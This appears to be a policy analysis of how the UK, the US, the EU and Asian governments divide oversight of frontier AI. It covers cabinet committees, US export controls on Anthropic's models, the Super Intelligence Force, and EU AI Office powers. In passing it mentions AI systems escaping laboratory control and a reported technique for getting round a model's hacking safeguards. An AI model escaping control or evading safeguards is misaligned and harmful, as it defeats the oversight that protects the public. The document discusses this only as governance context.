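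According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the Prime Minister responded by ordering an investigation into the cause, asking the pensions department to arrange an expert review of the lessons for the rest of government, and asking the cabinet secretary for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The cyber review therefore went to the most senior civil servant rather than the culture department, despite that department's new cyber duties. This was probably sensible, since few departments would readily open their systems to inspectors from a ministry known mainly for its work on museums and sport. But it also suggests that responsibility returns to the centre of government in an emergency, even when it has been formally assigned elsewhere.

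#### The AI Cabinet committee

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Cabinet committees are groups of ministers whose collective decisions bind the whole government, according to the Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees*. Neither the taskforce nor Narayan can make such decisions alone. If the health and business secretaries disagreed about an AI rule, the committee could settle the matter and both would have to accept its decision.

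Little else about the committee is public. The official announcement covers it in one sentence, which gives its purpose as unlocking the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. The announcement names no members besides Burnham and does not explain how the committee will work with the AI Taskforce. In late November the Cabinet Office's public list of committees still dated from 23 September, too early to include the new one. The natural arrangement would be for the taskforce to prepare the committee's papers and check that departments carry out its decisions, much as a secretariat does for the National Security Council, but the government has not confirmed this.

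The membership will matter a good deal. Starmer had also chaired a committee on technology. The May 2026 version of the *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* gives its other permanent members as the chancellor, the technology secretary and Starmer's chief secretary. The home, defence and health secretaries attended only when the agenda required it. A committee that has to deal with hacking, biological weapons and AI systems that escape control would need those ministers regularly, even if occasional attendance suited one concerned with digital services.

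Like the National Security Council, the committee depends heavily on the prime minister, who can abolish it at will, as the Institute for Government notes. Burnham's interest in AI is recent. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that the subject had seemed "largely peripheral" to him in July, and an UnHerd writer who thought that only the attack and the letter had made him truly concerned about it.

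### No AI bill yet

None of these arrangements gives the government new legal powers over AI companies. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law, with duties proportionate to a system's risk, stronger independent oversight and more transparency. The government's reply of 20 November stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Lord Wood had taken the same position in a written answer in September, saying that existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

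That works fairly well for a chatbot in a bank, because the bank already has a regulator, but badly for the danger AISI described nine days after the government's reply. A company may use AI to build a more powerful AI entirely within its own laboratory, before anyone uses the new system in a way that a sector regulator could oversee.

Others in Parliament wanted more specific measures. At an event there on 7 September, speakers called for licences for advanced AI and a statutory footing for AISI (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). The Labour MP Alex Sobel planned a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, but bills without the government's support rarely become law (MLex, 2026, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*). Onwurah's committee took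 a narrower approach. In a letter on the UK Parliament website, she asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face.

Burnham told the Liaison Committee that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill. He hopes the G20 will agree on them at a summit in Britain in November 2027, though he accepted that some safeguards might have to start earlier. An AI bill that waited for the summit would be unlikely to become law before 2028. In the meantime, the government is relying on its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. Burnham conceded that this bill does not fully cover the problems of AI. It also does not yet cover government services such as the pensions department, and ministers have promised only to review whether it should.

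## Who is in charge of AI in Washington?

US export law turned out to give the government something close to a power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI model. No British law gives ministers that power. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's use of export law led Anthropic to switch off two frontier models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that made review of such models voluntary and gave the main decision to the National Security Agency (NSA). Since October a task force under the Director of National Intelligence has been trying to coordinate the agencies, but the White House has published nothing that gives it power over them.

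### The agencies and their claims

Among civilian agencies, the Commerce Department had the strongest claim to be in charge of AI. Its testing unit, CAISI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards for industry. In May, CAISI reached new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). CAISI also oversees a rapid-response testing group that draws on several departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, so the government already had something like a small joint testing centre.

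But companies take part voluntarily, and CAISI is small. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the British AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press reported a somewhat wider funding gap.

Several other offices had good claims of their own:

| Office | Where it sits | Role in AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
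| CAISI | Commerce | Tests models under voluntary agreements |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Commerce | Decides which goods and technologies need an export licence |
| NSA | Department of War | Tests hacking ability and designates covered frontier models |
| Rest of the Department of War | Pentagon | Buys and uses models, and sets the terms of its contracts |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Independent regulator | Pursues unfair or deceptive business practices |
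| National Cyber Director and science adviser | White House | Advise the president and consult the agencies |

The Pentagon was also in a dispute with Anthropic, one of its suppliers. Anthropic had refused to drop two contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and declared the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute made it harder for outsiders to judge whether later decisions about Anthropic's models were made for safety reasons.

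### An order signed at the second attempt

By May the agencies were competing for control of model testing. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) reported a sharp split over a plan to give the intelligence agencies a bigger role in testing. According to Defense One, the White House had proposed an evaluation centre inside the intelligence community, and Commerce officials were pushing back. The NSA was already testing Anthropic's Mythos. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* identifies a third faction, made up of pro-industry aides. Much of this reporting relies on anonymous officials, who may have had their own reasons to talk, but later events fit it fairly well.

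*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump was ready to sign an order on 21 May and that the White House had invited top AI executives. He dropped it hours beforehand. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, told others that David Sacks, the investor who had been Trump's AI "czar", had talked him out of it in a last-minute call, Mint reports. The decision surprised and displeased Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who worried about AI-led attacks on banks. Their colleagues had spent months negotiating the text, but an arrangement that depends on the president's support is vulnerable to anyone else who can change his mind.

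Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found two notable differences from the May draft:

- Developers who take part would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.
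- The agencies would have to consult the secretary of commerce, through the head of the standards institute. The draft had named only the head of the institute.

Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won on timing but lost overall, because Trump signed practically the same document anyway.

The text in the Federal Register makes the Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security jointly responsible for the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework. They had 60 days and had to consult two White House advisers and Commerce. The NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the cyber agency CISA before designating a covered frontier model. The director need not consult Commerce, although Commerce's CAISI is the government's main civilian testing unit.

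The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Agencies still have their powers under other laws, including the power to control exports.

### The security memorandum

On 5 June Trump signed a second document, about how the security agencies should buy and use AI. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) tells them to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. They must also make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially change a system they depend on without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

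The memorandum also gives the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. Trump addressed it to 15 officials, including the head of the government's personnel office, but not to the secretary of commerce.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, two fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations read the memorandum somewhat differently. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sees testing moving from a civilian standards body to the security agencies themselves. That seems right for the models these agencies use, but CAISI went on testing commercial ones. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change from the Biden memorandum it replaced. He doubts whether people will trust this White House to keep its promises of accountability. Both want Congress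 involved, and Nguyen wants it to write the memorandum's main elements into law. He points out that the memorandum prohibits unlawful surveillance but leaves open who decides what is unlawful.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5, a frontier model for general use, in early June. In the weeks before, the company had tested its safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

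At 5.21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its strongest model for cyber security. The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, because American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

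According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Amazon had sent the administration a report on a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could do the same.

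The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June Commerce let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until Commerce withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and returned worldwide the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained new filters, which it said blocked the technique 99.9% of the time, and CAISI had tested them. The company warned that the filters would also block harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The letter withdrawing the controls, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited the export bureau's own evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands.

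#### Was it legal?

Commerce gave two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

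Mayer Brown said the directive departed from earlier practice in three ways. First, Commerce had not previously treated a model itself as controlled technology, although a January 2025 rule had covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Second, Commerce had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. Third, the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the directive covered foreigners from every country.

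A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. Commerce later withdrew the controls, which were most of what the customer had asked the court to stop.

#### Was it sensible?

Mayer Brown accepts that Commerce's fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given the models' reported ability to find and exploit flaws. But CyberScoop found that the abilities described in Amazon's report were by all accounts not cutting-edge. On the public evidence, the case for an emergency looks weak, though the government may have known more than it disclosed.

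Some observers suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat publicly. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW, so its concern probably extended beyond Anthropic. Still, it made that request before OpenAI's launch, whereas its directive to Anthropic was binding and came after launch.

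The timing suggests poor coordination. If Anthropic's account is right, one part of the government had helped test Fable's safeguards, and another then stopped the model because of a report from a different company. The June order should have helped prevent this, but agencies were only ten days into the 60 they had to design the voluntary framework.

Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at Commerce under George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He pointed out that the bureau that had stopped the two models was also allowing exports of advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process that Congress sets out in law and that relies on technical facts. Just Security suggested that without broader safety rules, Commerce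 might have no alternative to private, one-off directives.

### Did Commerce lose to the intelligence agencies?

Commerce seems to have lost influence over testing. In May the department removed the details of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. In June the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Trump's order, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

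The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) about the reports of this instruction is addressed to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rather than to the secretary of commerce, who oversees CAISI. This suggests that Budd thought the White House was making the decisions.

On 4 August, three days after the order's deadline, companies were still reviewing a draft of the voluntary framework in Washington. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and would share the details only with companies that might take part.

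But the intelligence agencies did not win outright. CAISI tested the filters that helped bring Fable back, and Commerce kept the legal power used to withdraw it. The May dispute over testing was mostly about who would advise the government on a model's dangers. In June, the power to stop a model mattered more, and an export bureau with no special part in the new review process held that power.

### The Super Intelligence Force

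On 29 September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where six companies signed a voluntary safety accord. The same day he ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI.

The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. He therefore now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). This job is unusual for an intelligence chief, but so is Clayton's background. He is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, in Trump's first term.

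Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter that the American press had obtained. The charter names three vice chairs: FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Office of Personnel Management head Scott Kupor. The members include Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) notes that the group reports to Trump and Wiles.

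None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, though the department houses both CAISI and the bureau that acted in June. Sacks, who had persuaded Trump to drop the May order, has an important role.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. Most of the division of work in the table comes from CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

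| Group | Leader | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and response | Michael | Develop ways for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks |
| Critical infrastructure | Kupor | Details not public |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Ferguson | Details not public |
| Accord working group | Clayton and Cairncross | See that companies carry out the September accord |
| Risk study by the president's science and technology advisers | Sacks | Cover cyber security and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of models |

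The Labor Department will receive findings on jobs and the economy. Some of these choices are odd, because Kupor's agency handles federal recruitment and pensions, while CISA, which protects critical infrastructure, belongs to Homeland Security. Since Clayton was also due to run Cairncross's office temporarily, he may lead the accord group alone.

#### What can it do?

The White House has not published details of the Force's powers. Under the charter reported in UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force*, the Force is to work with other agencies on recommendations for changes in the law. These could include requiring AI companies by law to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and ways around their safeguards. The final report should also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the danger of too much regulation.

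These are the tasks of a committee that writes a report. The published accounts mention no power over agencies' budgets or over who runs their AI units, and no right to see a model before its release. As intelligence director, Clayton has some influence over the NSA, but none over Commerce or the FTC. He told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any wrongdoing, so those agencies keep their powers and would make their own decisions.

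His best asset is probably his direct access to Trump and Wiles. In *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, Gold (2026) found in mid-October that his reviews in Washington were mostly positive, but that was four days after the first meeting, too early to say much about results.

### Are promises and existing law enough?

Trump argues that regulation could hold back an industry that he expects to matter more than the internet. MeriTalk reports that he said in September the government could look for "BAD" with "our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". The companies would police themselves under the accord. A voluntary system also has the advantage that officials can change it much faster than Congress can amend a law.

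Under the one-page accord described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promises to monitor its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team and then an independent auditor check that these controls work, and an independent board committee receives the reports. Trump called the promises "morally binding", but the accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn such promises into law.

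They might become a little more binding than that, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive the public. A company that advertised independent audits and then avoided them could be in legal trouble. But the FTC would have to discover the deception first, and a lawsuit after an attack with a pathogen would come far too late.

Clayton expects the rules to develop through dialogue and has pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Those are good models in some respects, because supervisors learn a lot from regular contact with companies. However, Congress gave both institutions legal powers. Banks listen to the Federal Reserve's advice partly because it can inspect their books and order changes, and the Force has no published powers of this kind.

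Democrats in Congress made much the same complaint. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or mainly good publicity. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew what authority he would have, or whether he would set safety standards or review the most advanced models. According to Politico, several influential Republican senators had not heard about the plan before Trump announced it. This lack of notice will not help the Force if it later asks Congress for new laws.

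Crowell & Moring warn that the accord may also raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development. Ferguson is vice chair of a body that promotes the accord, and his agency enforces antitrust law, so he might have to decide whether companies broke that law in carrying out the accord.

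### Two designs in Congress

A rival plan, the FRONTIER Act, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. According to Crowell & Moring, it also includes many of the accord's principles, such as strong internal risk management and evaluation by outsiders. The main difference is that the Act would make these principles legal duties, which companies could not abandon when they became inconvenient.

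The new official's rank would help, because under secretaries already run both the standards institute, which includes CAISI, and the bureau that controls exports. An under secretary for AI security could deal with them as an equal, whereas CAISI's director works for one of them. A conflict like June's, in which the government helped to test a model and then restricted it, would be easier to settle inside one department. But the secretary of commerce would still have to resolve disputes among the three under secretaries, and none of them could give orders to the NSA. The plan would therefore strengthen Commerce but leave its contest with the intelligence agencies unsettled.

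Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its secretary would sit in the Cabinet and could argue with the secretaries of war and commerce on equal terms. The department would also stop agencies from competing for the same scarce experts.

A department would be a much slower remedy. The auditors estimate that a large reorganisation takes five to seven years, so a department founded in 2027 would not be fully established until the early 2030s. Moving CAISI, the export controls on models and the NSA's testing into it would separate them from the trade and hacking specialists they now work alongside, while leaving them in place would give Washington another agency to coordinate. Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation and can veto the bill, so it has little chance of becoming law before 2029. He seems more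 likely to accept the FRONTIER Act, because it shares so much with his own accord.

### Which committee would oversee AI?

Congress, like the executive branch, divides responsibility for AI. June's export controls, the NSA's testing, the FTC's investigations and the risk to banks fall under different committees in each chamber. Since the November elections, members have been arguing about a special committee for AI, which could be select or joint.

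A select committee is the easier of the two to create, because either chamber can set one up by its own vote. It can usually hold hearings and publish findings, but it cannot send bills to the floor unless the chamber gives it that power. The House created a select committee on homeland security in 2003 and made it permanent in 2005, but dozens of other committees kept jurisdiction over parts of the subject.

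A joint committee has members from both the House and the Senate, which must agree to create it. Most only study and advise. The main exception was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, founded in 1946, which could write legislation for both chambers. It had expertise and could act quickly, but critics came to see it as too friendly to the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

Either kind of AI committee would need jurisdiction held by the chairs of existing committees, who have little reason to give it up, especially when AI attracts so much money and attention. The House adopts its rules at the start of each Congress, so early January 2027 is the easiest time to take it from them. If the House creates a committee then without transferring jurisdiction, its members could question Clayton about what happened in June, but other committees would still decide what happens to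 the FRONTIER Act.

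## How do the European Union and Asian governments divide AI work?

European Union law specifies which office oversees general-purpose AI models and which offices oversee most of their uses. This settles much of what US federal agencies still dispute, but by November 2026 only 11 of the 27 member states had appointed all the authorities they are responsible for. Japan and South Korea have given their top coordinating bodies a legal basis, while China relies on Communist Party bodies and India mainly on its existing regulators.

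| | Who sets priorities? | Who tests models? | Who enforces? | Who settles disputes between agencies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | EU legislators and the European Commission | The Commission's AI Office | The AI Office for general-purpose models, national authorities for most uses | The Commission in some cases, otherwise the authorities themselves |
| China | Party commissions and the State Council (the cabinet) | Companies, with checks by the internet regulator; state-backed laboratories | The internet regulator, police and industry ministries | Party and government leaders, in private |
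| India | The IT ministry, with a proposed group of ministries and regulators | A safety institute that works through universities | Existing regulators | The proposed group, by discussion |
| Japan | The prime minister and the whole cabinet | A safety institute that several ministries support | Ministries, under older laws | The cabinet |
| South Korea | A committee under the president | A safety institute inside a state research institute | Mainly the science ministry | The committee and the president |

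These are the arrangements on paper. The public evidence of how they work is fairly good for the EU and very thin for China.

### Models in Brussels, uses in the capitals

The European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that make general-purpose models. National "market surveillance authorities" supervise most products and services built with those models. Bodies of this kind already check whether toys and machines comply with EU safety law. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the authorities can obtain a company's documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties. A country may appoint several authorities but must choose one as the single point of contact.

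A European AI Board, with one representative from each member state, advises the Commission and helps national authorities coordinate. It cannot overrule those authorities, but the AI Act lets the Commission settle one important kind of dispute between them. If an authority in one country restricts an AI product and an authority in another objects within three months, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the restriction was justified. Neither the American task force nor the British Cabinet committee has published a procedure as clear.

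The division fits fairly well with the theory of when to centralise, because a model made available in one member state can reach users in all of them, while differences between countries' rules for hospital software do less harm.

### The amendments of 2026

The boundary between a model and its uses is awkward when one company makes both the model and the product built on it. A fault in a chatbot may come from the underlying model or from how the company turned it into a product, and an outside authority may not know which until it investigates.

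In July 2026 the EU moved this boundary. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) makes the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems whose maker also made the underlying model, or belongs to the same group of companies. The office also gains sole authority over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep several fields where special knowledge matters:

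- products already under EU safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices
- critical infrastructure
- certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide
- systems for the administration of justice

The AI Office's sole authority over AI developers generally does not extend to their customers. If a French bank used OpenAI's chatbot to help assess loan applicants, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, while French authorities would supervise the bank's use of the chatbot. An investigation of a wrongly refused loan could therefore involve both.

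A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to act. It must send its reasons through its country's single point of contact, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. That is a long time for an AI incident, though the office can also start an investigation on its own initiative. The office must notify a national authority before it restricts a system in that authority's country, but the authority cannot veto the restriction.

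The Commission has strong powers over these systems. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and demand access to the system. They can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the amounts. For general-purpose models, the Commission can also evaluate them, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

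Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The July regulation entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", but the office must still obtain its funding each year through the normal budget procedure. It can, however, recover the costs of supervision from companies that break the rules.

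The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Some governments contributed to the postponement by missing the deadline to appoint national authorities, which legislators gave as one reason the original law had been harder to comply with than expected.

### How many countries have appointed their authorities?

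The deadline was 2 August 2025. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) noted that the Commission's list still contained only eight of the 27 single points of contact in March 2026. Three of those appointments still needed final domestic approval.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, tracks the appointments in more detail. As of 17 June, it counted nine countries that had designated both kinds of authority the law requires, one to supervise the market and one to approve the organisations that certify products. Another 12 had made part of the decision, and six had designated neither.

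In November the Commission confirmed that 16 countries were still late, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026). Ten of them had made provisional decisions, while Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not chosen a body.

These counts do not quite match. The Future of Life Institute had classed Hungary as finished because a government decree had given the job to a minister. The "provisional" label may also mean very little. Estonia is not among the six countries without a body, but its justice and digital minister, Liisa Pakosta, told ERR News that the necessary decisions could come at the start of the next parliament's term (*European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*). She blamed the delay partly on the EU, which was changing the law while Estonia prepared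 to apply it.

The countries that have decided chose very different designs. Cyprus gave all the work to its communications commissioner. Italy made its cybersecurity agency the main supervisor and its digital agency responsible for approving certifiers. Finland spread the work among existing regulators for energy, transport, medicines and other fields. Ireland named 15 existing bodies and planned a new National AI Office to coordinate them.

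Most countries have built on existing regulators, which should be quicker than founding new ones. All 27 EU member states have named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, such as data protection and equality authorities. Governments mostly had to list bodies that already existed. Choosing a lead supervisor is harder because it gives one ministry's regulator authority that others may want.

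The Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025, but a Belgian who suspects that a local company's product breaks the ban may have no national AI supervisor to complain to. The AI Office generally could not step in, because it has no authority over most such products. The Commission can take a government to court for failing to appoint a supervisor on time, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked it to start that process.

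Pakosta would prefer a central EU authority. This has some appeal for Estonia, a country of 1.4 million people that would otherwise have to compete with technology companies for a handful of specialists. But a central body would know less about Estonian hospitals and courts, and someone in Estonia would still have to inspect them. A shared pool of technical experts might meet much of Estonia's need for specialists. The July regulation already allows the AI Office to borrow experts from national authorities, though it does not set up a way for those authorities to borrow experts from the AI Office.

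### The AI Office's first requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, which may be when the news became public. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen posted about the requests that weekend.

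One set of requests asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. A commission spokesman did not link either set to a finding of guilt. Such requests come before any formal investigation, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

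The Commission is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until they are ready, it will depend heavily on what companies and outside evaluators tell it.

Doubt about whether the AI Act covers models still in testing may matter more than the facilities. The summer's best-known incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, involved such models, and some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied, in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. On that reading, the office could act after an escape but could not use these rules to prevent one. The British government faces the same gap with AI built and used entirely inside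 a laboratory.

### China: rules from many departments, disputes behind closed doors

China regulates AI through a series of narrower rules instead of one comprehensive law. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, usually leads but issues the rules jointly with other departments. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, list four sets of rules, covering generative AI services (2023), labels for AI-generated content (2025), human-like chatbots (2026) and AI agents (2026). Seven departments, including the police ministry and the planning agency, signed the 2023 rules, and each enforces them within its own field.

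China's internet regulator has an advantage over the coordinators in Washington because it is also the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which President Xi Jinping chairs. A ministry that obstructs it therefore risks a dispute with the party leadership. A separate party commission, founded in 2023, directs science and technology policy.

The planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, mainly promotes the use of AI, while another institution mainly controls what AI services may do. In August 2025 the State Council published a plan called "AI Plus" to spread AI through industry, science and public services, and told the commission to coordinate it. The plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to be in use across more than 70% of its target areas by 2027. Only leaders above both institutions can settle a serious conflict between them.

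In China, companies that offer chatbots to the public must assess them for safety and register them with the internet regulator, whose provincial offices check the results. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. The assessments focus heavily on forbidden political and other content, so a good result is weak evidence about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. State-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai do more of the research on such dangers.

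The rules and registrations are good evidence that the departments can act together. Hardly any public evidence shows how they settle disagreements, because the party's commissions do not normally publish minutes. Outsiders see the joint rules that the departments agree on, but may never learn about a rule that one of them blocked.

On 3 November 2026 the planning agency said China intended to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The State Council had already put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but no such law followed in those years. A general law could settle which department leads on frontier models, but the announcement did not.

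### India, Japan and South Korea

India's IT ministry published its *AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. They propose an AI Governance Group, advised by a committee of experts, where ministries, sector regulators and advisory bodies would agree on a common policy. The national safety institute would supply research and testing. The ministry judged that existing laws could deal with most risks for now, so the central bank, for example, would still oversee AI in banks.

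This group is a committee in the terms used for cross-departmental bodies. It may help regulators notice gaps and avoid contradictory rules, but the guidelines are not law and give it no power to make a regulator act. The guidelines are evidence of what the ministry wanted rather than of how well ministries cooperate.

Japan went further in 2025 by passing an act on the promotion of AI that created an AI Strategy Headquarters. The prime minister leads the headquarters, and all other ministers are members. The headquarters drafts a national plan and can ask ministries and other public bodies for information and help. It held its first meeting in September 2025, and the cabinet adopted the first plan that December.

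The Japanese body has met and produced what the law required. But a plan that every minister approves may avoid the hardest choices between their priorities, and a group as large as the whole cabinet has little time for details. The act also contains no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses and advise companies, and otherwise relies on older laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, and on guidelines that it updated in March 2026. This approach may work better in Japan than elsewhere if companies there tend to follow official advice, but it is weak against a foreign developer that doesn't follow it.

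South Korea combines a coordinating body with a regulator. The president chairs the National AI Strategy Committee, which began work in September 2025 and published a draft action plan with 98 tasks that December. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, makes the science ministry responsible for most enforcement. The ministry can investigate companies and order them to correct violations. Since October 2025 its minister has also been a deputy prime minister, which should help in disputes with other ministries.

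The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That gives small companies time to learn the rules, but the ministry's record in 2026 cannot show how it would treat a powerful company that refused to comply. The committee's action plan should be easier to judge, because anyone can check in a year or two which ministries have finished their tasks.

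### What does a comparison of 24 countries measure?

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's study is the broadest recent attempt to compare such arrangements. They led it for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, and published it in November 2026. Zeng works at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge. The contributors include large Chinese technology companies and some Chinese public bodies, so several have an interest in how China's system looks. However, the detailed criteria are public, so other researchers could check the results.

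The team examined 24 countries, including China, India, Japan, South Korea and three EU members, using public documents up to 31 August 2026. They answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, grouped the answers under 22 indicators and placed the country in one of five tiers for each indicator. They did not combine the tiers into a national score or ranking.

The indicator on coordination between agencies covers seven facts:

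- The country has a national coordinating body or lead department for AI.
- That body has documented duties or procedures.
- A regulator has legal powers over AI.
- The country has an AI safety institute or something similar.
- The coordinating body has published meeting records, decisions or other work since 2024.
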